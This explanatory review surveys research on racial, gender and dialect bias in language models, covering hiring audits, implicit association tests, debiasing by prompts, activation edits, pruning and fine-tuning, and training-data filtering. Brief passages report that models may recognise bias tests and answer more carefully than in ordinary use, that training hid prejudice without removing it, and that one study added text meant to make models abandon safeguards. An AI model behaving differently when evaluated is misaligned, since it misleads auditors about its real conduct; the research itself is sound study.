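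The 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they are not estimates of what would happen in real trials, because no court would decide a case on one tweet.

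The team then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the words they associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hid the prejudice without removing it. They compared only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too, but the rating process could explain the result. Raters could easily spot an insult to a racial group, but the common rating datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

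Later models show the same bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from the GPT-4 series. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured Standard American English on every trait, mostly by small to medium amounts. The effect for being articulate was between 0.59 and 0.69.

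The gaps grew when a model saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A recruiter who asks a model to choose between two applicants may therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks about each separately. The amplification was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialects in a side-by-side comparison made the gaps larger still for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more favourable when race was explicit. The two results may be compatible, because naming a dialect is different from asking about a racial group. Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to rate the tweets rather than the people who wrote them. A low rating for "sophistication" may partly be a judgement of informal writing, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice against the writer.

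The bias also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found mostly medium to large effects against writers of German dialects. The exception was friendliness, where the result of an association task went against the stereotype. With Llama-3.1 70B, the direction of the bias stayed the same across three wordings of the prompt.

### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

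In 2025, Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test, for language models. The original measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when "men" shares a key with "career" than when "women" does is thought to associate careers with men, whatever they say about equality. A model's reaction time would mean little, so in the adapted test the model is given a list of words and told to pair each one with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes this method and builds on it.

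The score adds the share of career words paired with Ben to the share of family words paired with Julia, then subtracts 1. If a model pairs six of seven career words with Ben and five of seven family words with Julia, the score is:

6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57

A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every pairing goes against the stereotype. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed little bias when asked about the groups directly, but their pairings followed the stereotype to a significant degree for 15 of the 21.

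*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models by having them pair positive and negative words with "cisgender" or "transgender". The models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but in most cases they paired the negative words with "transgender". *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted a psychological test differently and found biased associations in only some models.

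It is unclear how much such associations affect decisions. The model has to choose one of the two names for every word, so it cannot answer that "salary" suits both. Its answers could also reflect a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions, just as a well-read person can know a stereotype without acting on it. Psychologists have long disagreed about what the original test measures in people, and one view is that it mainly picks up which words and groups often appear together in a person's surroundings. That would apply even more clearly to a model that learned from text. *Could you be wrong* (2025) used a follow-up prompt to get ChatGPT to question its own pairings, and it immediately identified them as biased.

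### Reasoning, and whether a model recognises the test

ChatGPT's reply suggests that a model might give less stereotyped answers if it could reconsider them. Many newer models do this by default, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on the 15 stereotypes that Bai and colleagues had confirmed, 50 times each, with and without such reasoning.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
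|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The scores of Claude and the OpenAI models fell by more than two thirds, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Claude's drop is more informative than OpenAI's because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the drop.

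A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens all learned associations. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. People restore peace and health, for example, but cause damage and illness. The models rated such words as equally neutral when asked, yet tended to pair "restore" with positive words and "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this for any model. Developers have no reason to train a model to treat these words evenly. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning reduces social bias by bringing in values that the developers trained into the model.

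Models might also recognise that they are taking a bias test and answer more carefully than they would in ordinary use. The size of the drop for each stereotype is consistent with this. Reasoning had the largest effect on pairings of race with guilt and the second largest on pairings of gender with careers, both well-known stereotypes. It had almost no effect on pairings about skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones offer the simpler explanation that words like "dark", "light" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may not notice that they refer to a social group. They did not examine the models' written reasoning, which might have helped to distinguish a model applying a principle from one that had identified a test.

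The hiring experiment leaves the same question open. Gao and colleagues took their names from the published lists of the two human experiments. A model trained on text about those experiments may associate a name like Lakisha Washington with studies of discrimination, and respond differently because of it. A tester could check by using equally distinctive names that do not appear in those studies, or by placing the same decision within ordinary office work. If the gap changed, the standard test would be a poor guide to how the model treats real applicants.

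### What a changed name can prove

If two applications differ only in the name, and a model consistently favours one name across thousands of pairs, then the name caused the difference. The studies of hospitals and hiring vendors could rarely establish a cause so firmly. Paired tests also bear directly on disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decisions depend on an applicant's perceived race has treated people unequally whatever the motive, even if it is a belief about which group works harder.

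The conclusion holds only for the signal that the tester changed. A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. A test of names also does not measure how the many Black people without distinctively Black names are treated. A language model that writes the résumés may make one candidate sound slightly better qualified while adding the sign of group membership. Yashwant and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model write a neutral résumé first and add the sign in a separate step.

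A model can pass a paired test and still exclude one group far more than another. Suppose the insurance company replaces its software with a language model that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. Among the applicants, 30% of the women and 10% of the men have such a gap. Swapping male and female names on these applications never changes the decision. But the model passes 70% of the women and 90% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. The test misses this disparity because it holds the employment gap, a proxy for sex, constant. Pymetrics' models never used a name, yet many of them had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

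The size of a gap also depends on who applies, because a name can only change a close decision. If nearly all of a company's applicants are clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, even a strong preference will affect few of them. A weak preference will affect many if most applicants are borderline. Gao and colleagues invented their candidates, so a 3-point gap in their test could be larger or smaller at a real employer. To measure it there, a tester would have to swap the names on that employer's applications and use the employer's prompt.

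## Experiments on removing bias from language models

A paired test can measure a model's preference for certain names. Researchers have tried to remove such preferences from trained models by adding instructions to the prompt, changing the activations, switching off parts of the network or training it further. (Filtering the text before training is a separate approach.) Many of these methods work in the test their designers used, but it is harder to make them work with a new prompt, a different task or another social group.

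### The first attempts, on word embeddings

Before chatbots, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that an embedding trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he", and set that position to zero for every word that does not refer to men or women by definition. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained embeddings that concentrated gender in one number in each vector, which users could drop.

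Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hid the bias. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first is the position on the she–he line. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.9) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.8, 0.9 and −0.7, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". The same thing happened with real vectors, which are much longer. After the correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

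To measure the remaining bias, Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half biased toward male and half toward female. A program without information about gender sorted them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time after the first method and 85.6% after the second, compared with about 50% by chance. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy after the first method and 97% after the second.

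Some of this is ordinary meaning rather than stereotype, since the words most closely linked to women included "bra" and "breastfeeding". But a hiring model built on the corrected vectors could still learn from old decisions to prefer one cluster of words over the other, much as the insurance company's model could use employment gaps as a proxy for sex.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. In 2023 two teams tried this on simple hiring and lending decisions, and the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether such instructions still work when the prompt contains the kind of detail a real employer might include.

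Karvonen and Marks took 111 résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another told the model not to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups or favour them. They averaged the results over the four instructions.

In the simple version, four models with downloadable weights had race gaps of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. One of the four, Mistral Small 24B, went from a gap of 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, although the anti-bias instructions had not changed. The gap disappeared when these commercial models wrote a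 short explanation before answering, but it came back when the prompt also said that only candidates in about the top 10% should get an interview. For that test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The largest average gaps were about 12 points, and some combinations of model, prompt and instruction reached 15.

These gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. One possible cause was the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, but when Karvonen and Marks deleted it from the prompt, the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps in the same direction appeared when the prompt described General Motors or Palantir instead. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, which used shorter prompts that did not describe the company's culture, the race gaps were at most about 3 points.

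Removing names from the résumés would not solve the problem. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a university's alumni technology network. Some résumés named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white and in the same two cities. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse. A university can also suggest prestige or a region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

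An auditor also would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent demographic group. In one case, it approved Tamika Williams and described her skills from a military career as transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

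### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to change what the model computes. Their method relies on earlier findings that many concepts correspond to a direction in a model's activations. If we treat the activations for a word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the points for prompts with white-sounding names lie, on average, further along some direction than those for prompts with Black-sounding names. The method, called affine concept editing, makes the two groups' positions along that direction equal:

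1. Run the model on short, invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. This is the direction, u.
3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations to that midpoint along u, and leave everything else as it was.

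The last step is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, v·u is its position along the direction, and v′ is the edited list. Suppose the two averages lie at 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1. An application at 2.6 moves down to 1, and one at −0.4 moves up to 1, so the two no longer differ along this direction. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every word or word fragment at every layer of the network.

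In the four models with downloadable weights, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked with both Meta's and General Motors' descriptions, and with the "top 10%" rule. It also reduced the gaps between universities, although the researchers had calculated the direction without any university names. This result is their best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the university. They could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because the method requires access to a model's activations.

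The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the approval rates come from the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
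| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in approval rates mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain the last row. If Black candidates had an 11-point advantage and the edit raised white candidates to the same level, the average would rise by only 5.5 points. An equally large advantage for women would bring the rise to 11 points, still short of the actual 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer that wanted to interview the same number of people as before would have to adjust its prompt or cut-off.

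When the researchers set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Zero can be far from any position a model normally uses, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical ones.

Apart from the midpoint, the edit uses the same geometry as the 2016 correction of word embeddings, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection may apply to it too. Information about race could remain in other directions, and a different prompt might lead the model to use it. Karvonen and Marks tested the model's decisions, which matter most to an applicant, and did not try to erase every association with race or gender.

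A smaller edit changes only the last layer before the model chooses its next word. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first look for the words that make a model most confident when it guesses a person's group. For gender, Llama-3.1's top adjectives included "gentle" and "nurturing". They then estimate how much each neuron, a unit that computes one of the activations, contributes to that confidence, and hold the most influential neurons at a constant value. They report less bias in three models with little loss of performance. Holding a neuron constant also removes its other contributions, so the method depends on choosing neurons that affect little else.

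### Side effects on other groups

Correcting one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One method was an anti-bias prompt. Two others set the position along a bias direction to zero, one in a single layer and the other in the last five. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small additional networks to change some of the model's parameters.

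They measured the results with StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation is that he doesn't speak English, another that he went to college and is a teacher, and the third that dogs have funny tails. The language score, L, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives at least one of the first two continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

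L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, each aiming one method at gender, profession, race or religion and measuring all four, which gave 640 measurements. The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, and the score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements of the other categories. Correcting for race, for example, lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points. The researchers attribute this to models not storing such categories separately. Texts about religion often also mention ethnicity and the roles of men and women, so an edit aimed at one will disturb the others.

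The combined score also falls if a model becomes less coherent, even if it is no more stereotyped than before, so the 31.5% is not a count of biases that grew. The journal version, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2026), describes damage to both coherence and performance on the debiasing objectives. It also warns that the results for religion are less stable because they rest on only 78 examples.

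Chand and colleagues also counted how often each method lowered the stereotype score in the category it targeted. BiasEdit did so in 72.5% of its experiments, the prompt in 45%, the five-layer edit in 42.5% and the one-layer edit in 35%. Only BiasEdit did better than a random disturbance, which would lower the score about half the time. Its result may overstate its effectiveness, since the researchers trained it on examples from StereoSet itself.

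The study is weaker evidence against Karvonen and Marks's edit, because that edit uses a midpoint instead of zero, acts on every layer and was tried on larger models. But Karvonen and Marks did not examine age, disability or religion, so their edit could have similar side effects.

### When identical treatment gives the wrong answer

All these tests assume that a model should respond the same way whichever group a prompt mentions. That makes sense for two applicants with the same résumé, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. Under US law, a synagogue looking for a director may limit its search to Reform Jews. A shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but may have to allow a hijab.

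*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. The paper introduces eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in only half of the questions. Four benchmarks test facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four involve value judgements, such as whether a stereotype about one group is more harmful than the same statement about another.

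They calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions a model answers correctly when it should distinguish between groups. Contextual awareness measures how often a model is right when it does distinguish between them. Suppose a model correctly picks a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly picks one in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Guessing would give about one third on both.

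Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two established fairness benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Anti-bias prompts made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups when they should not have.

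The results on facts are the most convincing. Many people would dispute the answers to some of the value questions, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit members of an underrepresented group. A low score on those questions may reflect disagreement with the researchers. The questions are also multiple choice and mostly reflect American or Western norms, so they give limited information about how a model would handle a longer conversation outside the West.

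The same problem could affect edits to activations. Moving the activations for every prompt to the midpoint between men and women may be reasonable in software that only screens job applications. In a general chatbot, it could interfere with answers to questions about military fitness standards, which differ by sex. A small change in the MMLU score does not rule this out, because few of the exam's questions depend on such distinctions.

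### Human review of biased advice

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch any bias that remains in the software. In one 2024 survey, only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard in 1,526 hiring tasks completed by 528 people.

In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Eight of the 16 jobs paid about $30,000 to $35,000 a year, and the other eight paid $110,000 to $135,000. The researchers generated work histories with a language model, had 40 other people rate them, and used those with the most similar ratings. To signal race, they added names and affiliations, such as a position in an Asian student association. All the candidates were men, and each participant compared white candidates with those of one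 other group.

The researchers simulated the AI advice, which let them control its bias. Participants saw tasks with no advice, neutral advice, moderately biased advice, and severely biased advice. The moderate bias matched that of three real ranking models, which favoured white candidates in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the job and the comparison group. At the severe level, the AI recommended only white candidates for the well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for the others. Some participants saw the same levels of bias in the opposite direction.

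Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whichever group the AI favoured, so they were not just using the advice to support a stereotype they already held. The trade publication HR Dive reports that when the advice was severely biased, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

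Experience with hiring or AI made no measurable difference. People who thought the advice was poor or unimportant relied on it differently, but it could still influence them. Taking an Implicit Association Test about race and status before choosing candidates, instead of afterwards, raised participants' chance of choosing people who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%.

People would probably follow the software less often in some real jobs than they did in the experiment. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and they would not have to work with anyone they chose. A recruiter who noticed that a recommended candidate was clearly weaker would have a reason to overrule the software. But a biased pattern is harder to notice than a weak candidate. If software favours white candidates 80% of the time, a recruiter cannot learn this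 from five résumés. Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study offers some support from real decisions, since doctors could overrule the software's choice of patients but corrected little of its bias.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a policy article about the experiment, argues that regulators should also treat this influence as a threat to people's ability to make their own decisions, and recommends additional impact assessments. A more direct check would be to give reviewers the results of paired tests, which show the pattern that isn't visible in individual résumés.

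### Which corrections work in a new setting

If reviewers tend to repeat a model's bias, a correction has to work on prompts its developers never tried. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested this by pruning Llama-3-8B, or switching off some of its parts. They asked the model how much to offer a seller for various products, changing only the seller's name, and it suggested lower prices when the name sounded Black.

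For each product, the researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they contributed to the output. They switched off neurons in the top 40% for Black-sounding names but outside the top 35% for white-sounding ones. They also tried pruning attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on earlier words. The table gives the difference between the average prices for the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation of the prices. A negative number means lower prices for Black-sounding names.

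| How the researchers chose what to prune | Gap after pruning neurons | Gap after pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| From the same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| From nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| From requests about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons almost eliminated the gap when the researchers chose the neurons using requests about the same product. When they used other kinds of request to choose what to prune, pruning neurons removed only 37% of the gap, and pruning attention heads removed almost none. At least 98% of the answers stayed within the model's original price range, so the method did little obvious damage.

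Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. Their design may exaggerate the context-specific part. To find neurons that mattered across contexts, they kept only those that appeared on all nine lists, so they switched off fewer neurons than in the single-product tests. Pruning fewer neurons could partly explain why the effect was weaker.

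Ma and colleagues argue that the law should hold a model's deployers responsible for its bias, because the companies that put a model to a particular use are better placed to test that use. Llama's developer cannot test everything the model might be used for, but a shop that uses it to suggest prices knows what it will ask. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable* that bias in a model "shifts depending on context". However, a deployer that reaches the model only through a developer's website or app cannot prune it without the developer's help.

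Further training has a similar problem. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions without enough information to answer. In one, Daniel and Susan both get difficult maths questions at an interview, and the correct reply to "Who is good at math?" is that nobody can tell. They compared an efficient standard form of fine-tuning with a targeted version that adjusted only neurons whose activity differed consistently between stereotyped and unbiased answers. These neurons made up less than 2% of the model's parameters. They then tested fairness in open-ended answers, which the training had not covered.

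| Model and training | Correct on BBQ | Fair open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 70.9% | 95.9% |
| Mistral 7B, standard | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Mistral 7B, targeted | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 76.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 97.1% | 90.6% |
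| Llama 3.1 8B, targeted | 98.2% | 92.4% |

Standard fine-tuning taught the models to pass BBQ but made their open-ended answers slightly less fair. Targeted training avoided most of that loss but improved open-ended answers only slightly. Adjusting all the parameters produced nearly perfect scores on BBQ but only about 30% on tests of general ability. The training examples covered six categories, including age, gender and disability, but not race.

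An anti-bias prompt worked well on some models and badly on others. Zhang and colleagues added text designed to make the models abandon their safeguards, then asked them to reconsider their answers without stereotypes. The request raised Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ from 35% to 76% but lowered Mistral's from 47% to 39%. Given these results and the failures that Karvonen and Marks found after adding company details, anti-bias instructions are hard to rely on without testing the exact model and prompt.

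Of these methods, Karvonen and Marks's edit has transferred best to new settings. They calculated it from short, invented scenarios, and it worked on real résumés, with different companies and with universities in place of names. But the invented scenarios already included hiring decisions, and the résumés all came from one field. Karvonen and Marks also cite a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and Tan, who used another method to remove race information from two smaller models. This method reduced bias by about half and transferred poorly between prompts. An employer using an edited model would therefore still need to run paired tests, and repeat them whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

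## Experiments on filtering training data and tracing bias to it

Keeping bias out of the training text would be better than correcting the model afterward, because a corrected model can show the bias again under a new prompt. But the bias is rarely in any one document. Suppose a language model's training text has 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he", and the model has learned to continue with "she" 90% of the time. If an engineer deletes one of the sentences with "she", their share falls to 89.99%. The engineer would have to delete 800 of the 900 to reach an even split, and a reader would find nothing wrong with any of the 800. Post-training on different data then changes the model's answers, so they may no longer match the pretraining text.

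### What filters remove

Developers have long filtered pretraining text, mainly to remove pornography, abuse and badly written pages. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which drops any page containing a listed word. C4, a large collection of web pages, used a list of mostly sexual terms, and in 2021 Dodge and colleagues examined what it had removed. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), Dodge's team found that such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, as well as harmless mentions of identity terms. The C4 list also removed a disproportionate amount of African American English. Also in 2021, Xu and colleagues found that models handled minority dialects worse after developers had "detoxified" them to reduce offensive output.

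In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the documents in C4 with and without the blocklist. The list reduced the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but reduced the documents in African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The counts for African American English are rough because they come from an automatic classifier. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

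Newer filters are often models that score each text for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Much of the text that remains also represents the dialect poorly. Native speakers thought 51% of the filtered C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

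Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more under-represented. In the 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues examined which groups four of these filters flag, using 72,659 web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The C4 blocklist flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 77% and 49%. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these percentages do not measure the share of all mentions that the blocklist removes.

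Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different.

### Different data, similar stereotypes

A filter that removes some groups' writing might still be worth using if it made models less prone to stereotyping. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models of the same size that differed only in their pretraining data. It used StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, which pairs sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. On both tests, a stereotype score of 50% is ideal.

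Filtering did not move the scores in a consistent direction. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models trained on the same data that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points between seeds, and the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44. A developer who trains one model with a filter and one without could therefore mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the filter.

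### Estimating the influence of one document

Training-data attribution works backwards from an output to the examples that contributed to it. It estimates how the output would change if a given example had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train the model again and compare, but for C4 that would mean training 365 million models. Researchers therefore estimate the answer from the finished model. A common method, the influence function, uses this approximation:

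change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(output) · H⁻¹ g(example)

The loss measures how improbable the model finds the output, and n is the number of training examples. For any text, g lists how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on that text. H describes how the training loss curves around the parameters' final values. If the losses on the output and the example depend on the parameters in similar ways, the result is positive, which means that removing the example would make the output less probable.

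Even the estimate takes a lot of computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, g has 7 billion numbers for every training document, and H has 7 billion times 7 billion, so researchers can only approximate H. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids calculating g for each document. The method adjusts the model in two opposite directions and looks for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two versions, but researchers still have to run both versions on every text they suspect.

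The estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimated influence of training examples corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting them.

Attribution works best for an output that depends on a few distinctive documents, such as an obscure fact that appears on two web pages. In the nurse example, each of the 900 sentences has about the same tiny influence, so small errors in the estimates determine which rank highest. Deleting the top ten would lower the share of "she" from 90% to 89.9%.

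### From pretraining text to output

Researchers can instead count a pattern across the whole training text and check whether the same pattern appears in the model's output. This requires public training data, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots do not provide. Much of the work therefore uses OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and intermediate versions.

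*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gender associations of 220 occupations in OLMo's pretraining text and in the model's output. The researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million short texts about the same occupations.

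The researchers measured how far each occupation's share of women was from 50% and averaged the distances. The average was 25 percentage points in the pretraining text and 35 in the output of the base model, the version before post-training, so the base model had exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Part of the increase may come from the researchers' decision to discard any output that mentioned both sexes, which makes the remaining texts look more one-sided.

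Post-training on example answers reduced the average distance to 21 points. A further stage that used preferences between answers raised it to 25 points, but now most occupations leaned towards women. Much of the stereotype remained, because traditionally male jobs such as construction still had fewer women than the others.

The data partly explain this case. The example answers used male words 61% of the time, more balanced than the pretraining text. In the preference data, the answers marked as worse were more male-dominated than those marked as better.

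Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, could not find such an explanation for OLMo 3, a later model. They asked four successive versions of the model to write about a worker in one of 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's sex. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after training on example answers, and 3.14 times as high at the end of post-training. If the base model made half of the workers in an occupation women, the latter increase in the odds would raise that share to 76%.

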